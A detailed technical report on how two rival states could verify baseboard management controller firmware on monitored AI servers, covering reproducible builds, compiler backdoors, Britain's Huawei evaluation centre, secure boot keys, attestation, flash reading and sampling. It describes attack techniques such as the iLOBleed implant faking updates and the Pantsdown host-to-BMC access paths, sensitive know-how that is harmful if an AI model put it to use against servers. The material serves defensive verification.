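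The auditors need to know the signature's exact position and length beforehand. If they agreed to ignore a whole 64 KiB block at the end of the firmware, the vendor could hide a small program after the signature. Any empty space in the block should contain a fixed value. Some signature methods include random bytes, which could carry a short hidden message. If that worries either state, it can require a method without them.

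The public key inside the image needs no exception, because the vendor can supply it with the source and both teams can build it in. Where the bootloader and kernel have separate signatures, the auditors treat each one the same way, starting with the innermost. If the states control the process, they can agree on the unsigned image's hash before having the image signed.

### When the compiler is compromised

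Two states can review every line of source code, get matching hashes and still have a backdoor in their firmware if both used the same compromised compiler. Ken Thompson, co-creator of Unix, described this kind of attack in his 1984 Turing Award lecture.

An attacker adds two functions to a compiler's source. One detects the source of a login program and inserts a secret password when compiling it. The other detects the source of the compiler itself and inserts both functions. The attacker compiles this version once, then deletes the additions from the source. Anyone who uses the compromised compiler to build a new one from the clean source gets another compromised compiler, and no source file contains a trace of the attack.

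A simpler form of compiler attack happened on a large scale in 2015, when altered copies of Xcode, Apple's programming tools, circulated in China and inserted malicious code into apps without their developers' knowledge. Unlike the attack Thompson described, it did not reproduce itself through the compiler's source.

David A. Wheeler's diverse double-compiling can detect a self-reproducing attack using a second compiler. Suppose A is the suspect compiler, S is its source, and T is an unrelated compiler.

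1. Compile S with T. The result, X, consists of different instructions from A, because T translates differently. But X should do the same job as A, since both come from S.
2. Compile S with X. Call the result Y.
3. Compile S with A, which should simply produce A again.
4. Compare Y with A. Two compilers that do the same job should give identical output from the same source, so Y and A should match exactly.

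If A contains Thompson's attack and T doesn't, X and Y will be clean, and Y will differ from A. Wheeler demonstrated the method on GCC, the compiler that builds most Linux systems, using Intel's compiler as T.

The method assumes that T doesn't contain the same attack. T can have ordinary bugs, or even a backdoor, as long as it translates S correctly. The auditors also need a compiler with reproducible output. They have to review S as well, because the method only shows that A matches S and wouldn't detect a backdoor written in S itself.

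The states' rivalry helps because each can supply its own second compiler, and an attack would survive only if both tests missed it. Yocto also allows a simpler version of the test, because it builds the compiler for BMC programs from source with whatever compiler the host machine has. If one team starts with GCC and the other with Clang, an independently written compiler, their finished images should still match. Starting with GCC from two different Linux distributions would be less convincing, since both copies may descend from the same older one.

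In another approach, the auditors avoid existing compilers by starting with a program small enough for a person to check every byte. This program builds a slightly better tool from readable source, that tool builds a simple compiler, and the chain continues until it reaches a modern GCC. In 2023 the GNU Guix project, which develops a Linux distribution, published a chain that starts with a 357-byte program.

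The small seed removes the need for a trusted second compiler, but someone has to review the source of every tool in the chain, including several large old compilers. The chain also runs on an existing operating system and processor, which could in principle alter the results. Each state could reduce this risk by running the chain on different hardware. For a first agreement, building with two independent compilers seems good enough, and the full chain can wait until both sides have complete OpenBMC images that match.

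### Britain's Huawei centre

For about a decade, Britain tried to match the source code of a foreign company, Huawei, to the company's products. Huawei had become a major supplier to British telephone networks after winning a contract with BT in 2004. The government wanted assurance about the equipment, and in November 2010 Huawei opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Banbury, Oxfordshire.

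According to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *1st Annual Report* (2015), Huawei owned and funded the centre, but the centre's first duty was to GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. Staff needed the clearance that the government requires for regular access to its most sensitive information, and GCHQ sponsored their applications. The managing director at the time had worked for GCHQ for 40 years.

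In 2013 a parliamentary committee questioned the centre's independence and recommended that GCHQ employ the staff. A UK Government review kept them as Huawei employees, mainly so that they would have full access to the company's equipment, code and design teams. The review also led to an oversight board with a chairman from GCHQ, a deputy from Huawei, and members from government and the telephone companies. The accountants Ernst & Young audited the centre's independence every year.

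The centre had 39 employees at the end of 2019 and completed 42 product evaluations that year. New recruits typically worked under escort for six months while waiting for clearance. The whole staff was only somewhat larger than the team of 25 estimated above for a single OpenBMC image, but it had to cover much of a large company's product range.

The centre first tried to match source to binaries in 2011 and failed. According to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2020*, it failed because Huawei's delivery team had been sending only part of the source. The board nevertheless concluded in 2015, and again in its 2017 report, that the centre had met its obligations and that the risks to national security were sufficiently mitigated. A competent team therefore spent years reviewing incomplete code that it could not match to the equipment in use.

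Huawei sent all the source again in 2017, finishing three months early, and every package contained more code than before. According to the HCSEC Oversight Board's 2018 report, the company's build process still could not produce the same binary twice. HCSEC and Huawei chose four products for a trial and, after considerable effort, made the build of one of them repeatable. The board now offered only "limited assurance".

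The next report was worse. None of the British operators could install the repeatable version, because it depended on other software versions that their networks didn't have. Validation of the other three products was unfinished. The HCSEC Oversight Board described build machines that still contained files from earlier projects, and compilers whose output varied with the machine's settings. It advised Huawei to fix the build process first, since more work on individual products would achieve little.

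The inspectors also found poor code. One version of a mobile base station's software contained 70 complete copies of the OpenSSL encryption library, in four versions. A later version had only six copies but still appeared vulnerable to ten publicly known OpenSSL flaws, some dating to 2006. Huawei's rules required safe functions for copying memory, yet some source files redefined the safe function's name to call the unsafe one. A reviewer who searched for the approved name would have thought the code was safe. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the part of GCHQ that led this work, did not attribute the defects to interference by the Chinese state.

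By the end of 2019 the centre had verified eight product builds. It accepted a build that was "equivalent to, not necessarily identical to" Huawei's binary, as long as it could explain the differences. The NCSC doubted that this progress would last, because Huawei produced the matching builds through a special project instead of its normal process. Different versions of the same product added to the work. Britain's four operators, for example, were using five versions of Huawei's 5G base station.

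The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2021* (2021) again reported eight builds, and it is unclear whether these were the same eight. Huawei had promised matching builds for all official releases of its carrier products sold in Britain from December 2020. The board still saw no overall improvement in code quality.

The United States put Huawei on an export blacklist in May 2019, and the centre, as part of Huawei, had trouble getting some of its testing tools. In November 2020 the centre moved to a separate company, still indirectly owned by Huawei, to escape the listing. Huawei also began replacing American components, so the centre had more hardware to examine.

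After the United States tightened its rules again in May 2020, the NCSC doubted that it could still provide enough assurance for some products. In July the UK government announced that operators would have to remove Huawei equipment from their 5G networks by 2027. The board expected far fewer new products to reach the centre, but in its 2021 report it still called the centre essential for managing the equipment already in use.

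### What changes when neither state owns the code

Britain was inspecting its own supplier and could threaten to stop buying, so Huawei had a commercial reason to pay for the centre and keep cooperating. Two rival states have no such leverage over the OpenBMC project, and they may have little over a vendor based in a third country. Their agreement would have to give vendors a reason to cooperate, for example by making an audit a condition for selling servers to monitored sites.

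The states, however, need much less from OpenBMC than Britain needed from Huawei. Huawei controlled the source and the build machines, so discovering the missing code and repairing the build took years. With upstream OpenBMC, either state can download the complete code and repair a recipe that gives inconsistent results. The British experience is still a close guide to auditing the vendor's private additions, so auditors should insist on a matching build before they spend thousands of hours reading that code.

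The two states would also depend less on a single group of inspectors. In Britain, everyone else had to accept the centre's word that a build matched. Two states can each build the firmware and compare hashes without letting the other's engineers into their laboratories. If one falsely claims a match, the other will notice immediately.

Flaws would be harder to handle. The centre normally reported them to the NCSC, the affected operators and Huawei at the same time, though in one case in 2019 it delayed giving Huawei the full details while Britain dealt with the risk. Rivals may keep useful flaws to themselves, and a matching build would not reveal that they had done so.

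The last and perhaps most useful difference is that two states with all the source for a BMC don't need to match the vendor's image. They can build a replacement, confirm that their two builds are identical and install that instead, provided the BMC accepts a signature other than the vendor's. British operators installed binaries that Huawei had built, so the centre had to reproduce the results of Huawei's build process, including its faults.

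## Who signs the firmware, and how to check what is running

Two states that have built identical images from source they both reviewed may still be unable to install them, because the BMC may accept only firmware signed by the vendor. Even if the update program accepted their image, secure boot would check the code again at the next restart, starting from a public key, or the hash of one, that the manufacturer permanently stored in the BMC chip. An intruder who writes to the flash chip by hand avoids the update program's check but still has to pass secure boot.

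Anyone who wants to replace the vendor's firmware therefore needs to know which keys the chip accepts and whether its owner can change them.

### The start-up chain of an ASPEED BMC

The AST2600, the chip in NVIDIA's GB200 and Vera Rubin BMCs, keeps its first keys in one-time programmable memory. This memory works like a row of fuses, since a factory can set each bit once and nobody can reset it. Engel (2019), in *Secure and Trusted Boot for ASPEED AST2600 BMC*, describes a start-up chain that IBM's engineers later built into OpenBMC for a Power10 server:

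1. Permanent code inside the chip copies a small first-stage loader from flash into the chip's internal memory. It checks the loader's signature against the keys in the fuses and runs the loader only if the signature is valid.
2. The loader contains another public key, which it uses to verify U-Boot, the full bootloader.
3. U-Boot verifies the Linux kernel, the device tree and the small file system that Linux needs at first, and then starts Linux.

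If an image fails its signature check, the BMC tries a backup image. Auditors should examine the backup too, because it could be an older release with a valid signature and a well-known flaw.

Engel's chain ends at the kernel, but the web server and sensor services are in the main file system, which Linux mounts later. U-Boot's documentation suggests extending the chain with dm-verity, a kernel feature that checks a signed file system. Without such a check, someone could alter a sensor service and leave every signature in the chain valid. Even with dm-verity, files in the BMC's writable storage would be outside the chain.

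Engel also planned an optional version for owners who want to replace the vendor's keys. It stores the key for U-Boot on a separate memory chip, and software can change that key only after someone moves a jumper, a small connector on the board. The owner can then sign U-Boot and everything that loads after it, but can't replace the keys in the fuses, so the vendor still controls the first-stage loader.

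This might be nearly enough for two states. They could run their own OpenBMC build on top of the vendor's loader, which is small enough to review closely. But the vendor could still sign a different loader that ignores the states' key.

A state might also be able to add its own key to the fuses. Reynolds (2020), in *Secure boot/signed images and GPL code*, quotes another OpenBMC developer, Vernon Mauery, who considered the AST2600's options poor but said a new key could go into any slot left empty at first. However, Engel's design write-protects the fuses, so the states would have to arrange with the manufacturer to add their keys before the servers left the factory.

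Inspectors also need to confirm that secure boot is on. According to Eclypsium, OpenBMC appears to leave it off by default, which suits developers but not a data centre. A signed image is little evidence that secure boot is on. When IBM began signing the first-stage loader for its Power10 machines, Jeffery (2021) noted in *meta-ibm* that the chip also starts a signed loader with secure boot disabled.

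The fuses may also hold a development key, which Engel describes as a well-known key pair for use during firmware development. Anyone could therefore sign firmware with it if factory staff forgot to disable it. Inspectors would probably need documents from ASPEED to read these settings, since Reynolds told OpenBMC's security group in 2022 that he believed the AST2600's specifications were not public.

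### Caliptra's two signatures

Caliptra is an open design for a root of trust that chip makers build into their own chips. It began at OCP, and the CHIPS Alliance (2025) now hosts its code and published version 2.0 of the specification in July 2025. Both the circuit design and the firmware are public under the Apache licence. According to the specification, the root of trust should be inside the chip it protects because an attacker with reasonable skill can defeat a separate security chip by inserting an interposer, a device that sits on the wires to the flash chip and changes what passes along them.

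Caliptra's firmware needs signatures from both the vendor and the owner of the device. The hash of the vendor's public key is in the fuses. The owner's public key normally comes with the firmware image, and Caliptra keeps it in memory until the next cold start. Any update before then needs valid signatures from both.

Because the owner's key comes with the image, someone with a copy of vendor-signed firmware could swap in another owner key and signature before a cold start. Chip makers can prevent this by adding fuses for the hash of the owner's key. Caliptra then refuses to start firmware that lacks that owner's signature. On chips without these fuses, an inspector can still detect the swap, because Caliptra includes the hash of the owner's key in its attestation reports.

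The two signatures directly protect only Caliptra's own firmware. In passive mode, the surrounding chip loads everything else and gives Caliptra the hashes to record. In subsystem mode, new in version 2.0, Caliptra also checks a list of the chip's other firmware and authorises each item before it runs. The states would have to find out which mode a given BMC chip uses, and whether the OpenBMC image is on that list.

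The specification lists Google's and Microsoft's own cloud chips and AMD's server chips as committed users of Caliptra, but that doesn't show that a particular server contains it. Eclypsium reports that one BMC chip, ASPEED's AST2700, supports Caliptra. NVIDIA's Vera Rubin boards still use the AST2600, so an agreement covering today's AI servers would have to work with the older fuses.

OpenPRoT is a related open project for the platform root of trust, the component that protects the firmware of a whole server board. When Caliptra runs in passive mode, a component of this kind handles firmware updates and recovery, and OpenPRoT appears meant to supply open firmware for it. ASPEED Technology (2026) announced on 10 August 2026 that it would present an OpenPRoT security architecture at an OCP summit. The announcement suggests industry interest but is not evidence that servers already ship with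 OpenPRoT.

### Who could hold the keys

An agreement could give the signing key to the vendor, the host state, both states together or a third party.

| Key holder | Advantage | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor | Works on existing servers, with quick fixes | The vendor can sign a special image for one site, and the states can't install their own build |
| Host state | Removes a foreign vendor's control, with quick fixes | The host state can sign firmware that reports false data |
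| Both states together | Neither can change the firmware alone | Either can block an urgent patch |
| Third party | Can act when the states disagree | Both states have to trust it, and a thief needs to rob only one organisation |

The chip's ownership rules can undermine any of these choices. OpenTitan is another open root-of-trust chip, and under its *Ownership Transfer* procedure, either the chip's creator or its current owner can endorse a new owner's keys. If a joint key depended on such a chip, the states would need to know whether the creator could hand the machine to someone else without asking them.

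Requiring both states to sign does not necessarily require a chip that checks two signatures. The AST2600 uses RSA keys, and two people can share an RSA private key so that neither can use it alone. In simplified form, an RSA signature on a hash *h* is *h* raised to the power *d*, where *d* is the private key, keeping only the remainder after division by a large public number *n*. The states split *d* into two parts that add up to it, *d₁* and *d₂*. Each raises *h* to its own part, and they multiply the results:

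*h*^*d₁* × *h*^*d₂* = *h*^(*d₁*+*d₂*) = *h*^*d* (remainder after division by *n*)

As a small example, let *n* be 33, *d* be 7 and *h* be 5. The host state holds 2 and calculates 5², which is 25. The inspecting state holds 5 and calculates 5⁵, which leaves a remainder of 23 when divided by 33. Multiplying 25 by 23 gives 575, which leaves a remainder of 14, the same as 5⁷. Anyone can check the signature, 14, with the public key, 3, because 14³ leaves a remainder of 5, which is *h*.

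Real keys have hundreds of digits, and the states would need a way to create *d* without either seeing all of it. Sharing a key is harder with Caliptra because it uses other types of signature, including newer ones meant to resist quantum computers. The states could put a joint key in the owner's role, but Caliptra's firmware would still need the vendor's signature, so the vendor could also block an update, for instance if sanctions forbade it to serve the host state.

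### A patch that one state refuses to sign

Suppose the two states share a signing key for 10,000 BMCs, and a researcher publishes a flaw that lets anyone on the management network log in as administrator. The host state builds an image with a twelve-line fix and asks the inspecting state to sign it. The inspecting state refuses because the update also changes a function that handles power readings, and it wants two weeks to review that change. The host state suspects that the inspecting state's intelligence service wants the delay so it can exploit the flaw.

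The refusal is consistent with either suspicion. Meanwhile, even without a new image, the host state can restrict the management network to a few known computers, or switch off the vulnerable service if the firmware has a setting for it. These steps may not help if an attacker can also reach the flaw from the server's own operating system.

The states could prepare for such a dispute by signing a rescue image in advance. It would contain only the functions needed to run a server safely, such as power control, temperature readings and updates, and the host state could install it without asking. This works unless the flaw is in a component the rescue image keeps.

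They could also give a third party a copy of the inspecting state's part of the key, to use only after a deadline. Under the RSA method above, the third party could then complete a signature with the host state, but the third party and the inspecting state could not sign anything without the host state, so they could not install firmware without its knowledge.

A simpler solution is an emergency key that the host state can use by itself. In Engel's design with replaceable keys, the BMC records which key verified the firmware, so an inspector would learn that the host state had used the emergency key. The inspecting state could then rebuild the image from the published source and examine the change.

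This weakens prevention but speeds up repairs, which seems a good trade-off for power monitoring. A few days of unreviewed firmware could falsify a few days of readings, but the host state could lose control of the whole cluster if a login flaw stayed open for two weeks. The host state also has physical access to the machines, so even a joint key can't fully prevent it from running other firmware. Still, the states should agree on how long an emergency image may stay in use.

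After any repair, the states also have to stop the BMCs from accepting the old image, which still has a valid signature. Caliptra can refuse versions that the owner no longer authorises. For other chips, they should ask the vendor how the BMC blocks older releases.

### When the signature check fails

Supermicro needed three attempts over more than a year to fix one weakness in how its BMCs verify new firmware. In January 2025 the company disclosed that an image altered by an attacker could pass the check. SecurityWeek's *Patch Bypassed for Supermicro Vulnerability Allowing BMC Hack* reports that an Nvidia researcher found the flaw and the security company Binarly then found a way around Supermicro's patch. Binarly also found a similar flaw in other products. According to SecurityWeek, an attacker could use this second flaw to bypass the root-of-trust feature that should have protected the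 BMC if the upload check failed.

Supermicro released new patches, and Binarly bypassed those as well. Binarly's *Supermicro BMC firmware update validation bypass* attributes one of the resulting flaws to an incomplete fix and warns that an attacker could trick an administrator into installing a malicious image. Ivanov (2026), in *Have you patched?*, confirms that the January 2026 patches solved the problem, but Supermicro had not changed its signing keys. Ivanov found that other checks now prevent downgrades to the vulnerable versions, but still recommends new keys.

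Supermicro's *Vulnerability Disclosure* lists more than 100 affected boards in the last round. Some are from the X12 generation. Chen and Oswald's voltage attacks had failed on one X12 board, partly because it accepted only signed updates. Exploiting the flaws required administrator rights, and Supermicro knew of no malicious use.

According to IBM's *Security Bulletin* (2026) of 15 August, the flaw in the company's firmware update process was a path traversal, in which software fails to keep a file inside its intended folder. It affected eight Power10 models, and IBM advises customers to validate an image's integrity before installing it. The signature-checking code also had a flaw, and uploading a malicious signed file may make the BMC unavailable, according to IBM's *Security Bulletin* on CVE-2026-22796.

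In all of these cases, the danger came from code that handles a file before anyone has verified that the file is safe. The two states know the hash of the image they approved, so an operator can avoid part of this risk by checking the file's hash against it on a separate computer before uploading the file. This helps an operator avoid uploading a bad file by mistake, but it doesn't protect the inspecting state if the operator is dishonest.

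### Why inspectors can't rely on version numbers

An inspector can't reliably tell what a BMC is running by logging in and reading the version number, as the iLOBleed implant shows. Amnpardaz, an Iranian security company, discovered the implant in 2021 in iLO, HPE's management system. The Record's *Threat actor uses HP iLO rootkit to wipe servers* reports that the company had investigated incidents since 2020 in which an attacker disguised the implant as an iLO firmware module and used it to survive reinstallations of the server's operating system.

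When an administrator tried to update the firmware, iLOBleed blocked the update and displayed a fake progress screen. SecurityWeek quotes its discoverers as saying it faked success "with all the right messages and logs". The attackers could also install iLOBleed through the server's operating system, so disconnecting the management cable didn't keep it out.

Eclypsium's *The iLOBleed Implant* mentions a very visible sign that gave the false version away, but inspectors can't count on the next attacker making such a mistake. They also can't assume that a patched server is clean. In *More information on iLOBleed Rootkit* (2022), a thread on HPE's forum, a member of the Amnpardaz team writes that the company had seen attacks on fully patched servers, though it had found the lasting implant only in iLO 4.

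### Measured boot

Measured boot gives an inspector better evidence than a version number. Before each piece of firmware starts, the previous one calculates its hash and sends it to a protected register. In Engel's design the register is in a TPM, a small security chip on the board. The TPM doesn't store each hash separately. It combines the new hash with the value already in the register:

new value = hash(old value, new measurement)

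Suppose the register starts at zero and the BMC measures the first-stage loader, then U-Boot, then Linux. If U-Boot is different, its measurement changes, and so does every later value of the register. Malicious code in U-Boot can add measurements, but it can't remove its own measurement or find additions that would restore the expected value. The BMC keeps a readable log of the measurements. The inspector repeats the calculation from the log and compares the result with the value the TPM signed.

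Engel's optional design also measures the U-Boot public key and the jumper position, so the register shows whether someone has changed the key or set the board to skip a check.

Caliptra makes the device's identity depend on its measurements too. At start-up, it combines a value derived from a secret number in the chip's fuses with the hash of its first firmware stage to create a signing key. The next stage gets a key that depends on its own hash. Altered firmware gets a different key, so it can't sign as the approved version. The certificates also show whether someone has unlocked the chip for debugging.

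A vendor that had kept copies of the factory secrets could still imitate the chips. Caliptra partly addresses this by letting the owner add new random data to the fuses on delivery. This produces a new identity that depends on both the factory secret and the new data, so someone who has only the factory secret can't recreate it. The states would have to register the new identities in person, because otherwise they could register an imitation.

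The start-up software can also fail to record something. Caliptra can store at most eight measurements before its main firmware runs. If the surrounding chip sends more, the specification requires Caliptra to disable attestation until the next cold start. When the security company NCC Group (2023) reviewed Caliptra for Microsoft, it explicitly aimed to ensure that nobody could silently drop a measurement. An agreement should treat a missing report as a failed check until someone has explained why it is missing.

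Even a complete report covers only what the firmware measured at startup, so it doesn't show whether an attacker has since broken into a running service. It may also leave out the settings in writable storage and the identity records that a shared NVIDIA image uses to identify its board. Trusting the rest of the report requires trusting the chip that makes the first measurement.

### Attestation with a fresh challenge

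If a BMC simply sent the same signed report every day, a dishonest operator could record one and replay it after changing the firmware. SPDM (Security Protocol and Data Model), a DMTF standard for identifying and checking components, prevents this with a random challenge:

1. The inspector's computer generates a large random number and sends it to the device.
2. The device signs the number together with its measurements, using a private key that never leaves it.
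3. The inspector checks that the signature is valid, that the random number is the one she sent, and that a certificate connects the key to a known device.
4. She compares the measurements with hashes from the image that both states built.

A recording of an old response fails because it contains the wrong number. Caliptra can produce the signatures for this exchange, so a chip that includes it doesn't need a separate security chip to hold the key.

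Reproducible builds let the inspector check the device's firmware against the states' own hashes. Without that comparison, the inspector could confirm only that the device runs the firmware the vendor says it should.

A fresh answer can still come from the wrong device. The host state could keep one untouched BMC in a back room and forward every challenge to it. To prevent this, the inspectors should record each device's key while standing beside the server, and then require an answer from every recorded key. The host state could respond by moving the genuine BMC to the back room and putting another one in the server, which would be fairly easy if the BMC is on a removable card. The inspectors would need seals or occasional visits to guard against such a swap.

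### How Bolted let cloud tenants check their own servers

Cloud customers have a milder version of the inspecting state's problem, because they use machines that someone else owns. *Supporting Security Sensitive Tenants in a Bare-Metal Cloud* (Mosayyebzadeh, Mohan and colleagues, 2019) describes Bolted, a system built for tenants who rent whole physical servers and don't want to take the provider's word about the firmware.

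In Bolted, a newly rented server first enters an isolated network called an airlock. A program on the server sends the tenant signed hashes of the firmware and other start-up software. The tenant compares them with a list of approved hashes and admits the server only if they match. The tenant can then keep checking the software as it runs. The firmware has a reproducible build, so the tenant can inspect the source and calculate the expected hash without asking the provider.

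Mosayyebzadeh and colleagues prefer this comparison to a signature check because old firmware with a known flaw can still have a valid signature. With a list of hashes, the tenant decides which versions are acceptable. Two states could likewise remove a vulnerable release from their list on the day they learn of the flaw, even if the BMC would still start it.

Preparing a server took about three minutes, and attestation made that step about 25% longer. Many programs that read and wrote little data slowed negligibly, while data-heavy ones slowed by about 30% under the stronger security settings. These figures are for general-purpose servers and include the overhead of encryption, so they don't predict the overhead of checking a BMC.

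Bolted differs from a joint audit in two ways. It measured the server's main start-up firmware, and in 2019 the researchers knew of no standard, working method for attesting the firmware of GPUs and network cards to an outsider. They also trusted the provider to keep the data centre physically secure and excluded attacks that required touching the machines. An inspecting state can't make that assumption, because the host state controls the building.

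### Reading the flash chip

Inspectors can read the BMC's flash memory directly instead of relying on the data the BMC reports. With the server unplugged, a technician attaches a reader to the chip, copies the contents and calculates a hash for each region. The regions holding the bootloader, kernel and read-only file system should match the approved image exactly. The backup image needs the same check. Settings and logs will differ between machines, so inspectors have to compare the settings with an agreed list.

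They should not get the copy from the BMC itself, since an implant could return a clean image. Padvish's *HP iLO Security* describes a tool from iLOBleed's discoverers that copies HPE's firmware and compares it with a list of known good versions. The comparison is sound, but it proves less if an implant can interfere with the copying. Copying the firmware with an external reader while the server is switched off prevents this.

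The host state may fear that the inspectors will use the reader to write to the chip. The host's technician could operate the reader while the inspectors watch, or each state could bring a reader and make a separate copy.

| Method | What it would show about an implant like iLOBleed | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Version query | Possibly nothing, since the implant can report any version | Any firmware that gives a false answer |
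| Measured boot | A changed hash, if the stages that do the measuring are intact | Changes after start-up and anything outside the measurements |
| SPDM with a fresh challenge | The same changed hash, with no chance to replay an old report | An answer from another device, as well as the gaps in measured boot |
| Reading the flash chip | The altered firmware itself | Programs that exist only in memory, and hardware that gives the BMC different code |

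An interposer would defeat a flash reading if it gave the reader the approved image and gave the BMC a different one. Inspectors could look for extra parts on the board, but that takes longer than copying a chip. Combining the methods makes cheating harder, because the host state would have to produce a fresh signed report with the approved hashes, leave the approved image on the flash chip and still run different firmware.

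### How many controllers to check

Remote attestation can cover every BMC in a data centre, but opening thousands of servers to read their flash chips would be slow and disruptive. Inspectors can choose a random sample instead. If there are *N* controllers, someone has altered *k* of them, and the inspectors check *n* at random, the chance of finding at least one is approximately:

1 − (1 − *n*/*N*)^*k*

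If 300 of 10,000 controllers are checked, each altered controller has a 97% chance of not being in the sample. If 100 are altered, the chance that none of them is checked is about 5% (0.97 to the 100th power).

| Altered controllers out of 10,000 | Chance of finding at least one in 300 checks | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95% | about 295 |
| 10 | 26% | about 2,590 |
| 1 | 3% | 9,500 |

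A small random sample is therefore likely to catch widespread cheating but can easily miss a few carefully chosen machines. The inspecting state's main worry is false power readings, and hiding much power that way would take many altered machines. If altered BMCs report a third less power than their servers use, and all the servers use about the same amount, the host state would have to alter 3,000 of the 10,000 BMCs to hide 10% of the cluster's power. A random check of 30 BMCs would miss all the altered ones only about twice in 100,000 attempts.

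A power management controller, however, reports for a whole power shelf, so altering a few of these could hide much more. But there are far fewer of them, so the inspectors could read them all.

A host state looking for a foreign backdoor is in a weaker position if it relies on sampling, because one altered BMC may be enough for espionage and 300 checks would probably miss it. But the host state owns the machines and can check the rest at any time.

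If ten altered controllers stay in place and the inspectors draw a new sample of 300 servers every month, their chance of finding at least one rises from 26% after the first inspection to about 97% after a year. This assumes that the host state can't predict the sample or restore the approved firmware before the inspectors reach a server. With a day's notice it could easily restore 300 machines, so the inspectors should draw the sample on site and keep the chosen servers in view until they have read the chips.

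## What stays under the vendors' control

Even if inspectors find the approved image on every BMC they check, and every controller returns the right hashes when challenged, the image still runs on a chip that neither state designed. Other processors beside it run their makers' own code. The chip or any of these processors could override the agreed firmware or feed it false data.

### Closed parts beneath and beside the firmware

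The table shows what is typical. An auditor would have to confirm each entry for the board in question.

| Part | What it can reach | Public source | Who signs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| BMC chip's circuits | Everything the BMC stores or passes on | No | Nobody; the factory fixes them |
| BMC chip's boot code | The choice of first-stage loader | Not for the AST2600 | Nobody; it is part of the chip |
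| Programmable logic on the board | Power, resets and sometimes the wires to flash chips | Rarely | The board's maker, if the chip checks signatures at all |
| Intel's management engine | Host memory, and on some systems a network port | No | Intel |
| AMD's secure processor | Host memory and the start of the main processors | A small part | AMD |
| GPU firmware | GPU memory, clock speeds and power readings | No | The GPU's maker |
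| Network card | Management traffic on a shared port | Rarely | The card's maker |

The BMC's boot code determines which signatures are valid. If it accepted an undisclosed key, the holder of that key could replace everything that loads afterwards. A test key left in by mistake is also dangerous, and such keys do reach customers. Binarly's *Use of RSA test keys for BMC RoT implementation* traces the start-up chain of Supermicro's BMCs and lists at least 25 models as probably affected.

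Programmable logic chips are small components whose circuits the board's maker configures after the chips are manufactured. They switch on the supply voltages in the right order and release the processors from reset. On some boards they also set which controller is connected to which flash chip. Such a chip could in principle give an inspector's flash reader false data, as an interposer would, but there would be no extra part to raise suspicion because the chip belongs on the board.

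Intel builds its management engine, a small separate processor, into its server chipsets. The engine starts before the main processors and can reach their memory, and on many servers it also supplies the BMC with power readings. Only Intel can sign the engine's firmware, but in 2017 the researchers Ermolov and Goryachy ran unsigned code on the engine. AMD has published the source code for the part of its equivalent that manages encrypted virtual machines. NVIDIA's GB200 contains neither because it uses NVIDIA's own main processors, which start from firmware that NVIDIA signs.

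NVIDIA published the source of its GPU driver's kernel modules in 2022. The driver still loads a large closed firmware file onto a processor inside the GPU, and that processor accepts only firmware signed by NVIDIA. The management controllers may have to rely on this firmware for readings of the GPU's power use, and if it reports a false value, even a BMC that works correctly would pass it on.

A network card matters most where the BMC shares the host's port. The card sorts incoming traffic by address and passes the BMC's traffic to it, so it can read, delay or drop management messages. Encryption should stop it from forging them, but some of the firmware Moore studied accepts unencrypted commands in the middle of an encrypted IPMI session, and the card could insert such commands. Leaving the shared port unused may not be enough, because an IPMI command can switch the BMC over to it. This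 command requires administrator rights on Dell, Lenovo and Cisco machines, but only the lower operator level on Huawei's.

### Pantsdown

Every part of a BMC chip has an address, including its memory, its settings and the controller for its flash chip. Anyone who can read and write all these addresses controls the BMC, whatever firmware it runs.

In January 2019 Andrew Jeffery, Benjamin Herrenschmidt, Jeremy Kerr, Russell Currey and Stewart Smith disclosed that two generations of ASPEED's chips, the AST2400 and AST2500, gave the host this power. They nicknamed the flaw Pantsdown, and its catalogue number is CVE-2019-6260. *CVE-2019-6260* (2019), the detailed notice, describes these paths into the chip:

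| Path | When power first arrives | What it gives access to | How firmware closes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| iLPC2AHB, on the bus between host and BMC | Open | Every BMC address | By switching off a group of functions, since the obvious setting blocks only writing |
| P2A, through the BMC's graphics device | Open | Every BMC address | With settings in the chip's system control unit |
| X-DMA, a circuit that copies memory | Open | All the BMC's memory, if the bootloader doesn't restrict it | By limiting it to graphics memory |
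| Debug serial port | Open | A command line for anyone who sends a fixed password | With one setting |
| LPC2AHB, on the same bus as iLPC2AHB | Closed | Parts of the chip, if misconfigured | By leaving it off |
| A second P2A, through the BMC's own PCIe device | Closed | A limited range of addresses | By leaving it off |

ASPEED built these features on purpose and documented them in its programming guide. They let developers rescue a BMC with broken firmware and let a host drive BMC hardware that had no firmware of its own. OpenBMC, AMI's firmware and Supermicro's were all vulnerable because they ran on the same chips.

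Using the two paths that reach every address requires full rights on the host but no BMC password. Someone with those rights could copy or replace the BMC's firmware, change the administrator's password in memory, or stop the BMC's processor until somebody cut the power.

In an ordinary data centre, the same company usually controls the host and the BMC. According to a note in *drivers/aspeed/common*, quoted by Rudolph, closing the graphics path is necessary when different parties control the two, as when a cloud company rents out whole servers. A monitored server is similar, because the host state runs the operating system while both states have agreed on the BMC's firmware.

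The checks on the approved image might also miss such an attack. Eclypsium's *Quanta Servers (Still) Vulnerable to Pantsdown* describes a test in which the company's researchers used the flaw to change the BMC's web server while it was running. They altered only the copy in memory, so neither measured boot nor a reading of the flash chip would have shown the change. The host state could change a sensor service in the same way to lower every power reading.

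### How long the known paths stayed open

Firmware can close a path only after the chip has started. On the AST2500, the paths are therefore open briefly at every cold start, and a full reset of the chip reopens them until the firmware closes them again. OpenBMC's bootloader closes them early in its run. Jeffery (2019), in *Socflash says the bmc is write protected*, explains that a manufacturer can use a start-up feature of the chip to close them before the processor's first instruction. He calls the bootloader the pragmatic choice, however, because it can change individual settings without disturbing the others.

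ASPEED gave the AST2600 an option to disable the paths permanently. OpenBMC's bootloader also closes them on every AST2600, according to Weiss (2022, *aspeed*). But software on the BMC can reopen at least one. A Linux kernel change by Stanley (*soc*) lets a program switch LPC2AHB back on, because some hosts load their start-up firmware that way. Auditors should therefore ask which paths the manufacturer permanently disabled, and search the source for code that reopens the rest.

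Closing the paths took years after they became public. OpenBMC at first left the decision to the maintainers of each board, since some boards used the features. Weiss did not propose closing them by default on the older chips until April 2022. Weiss's next version of *aspeed* kept an exception for systems that need one of the affected functions. According to *MCTP over PCI on AST2500*, a thread on OpenBMC's mailing list, closing the graphics path also stopped a video driver on the host from working on older Linux kernels.

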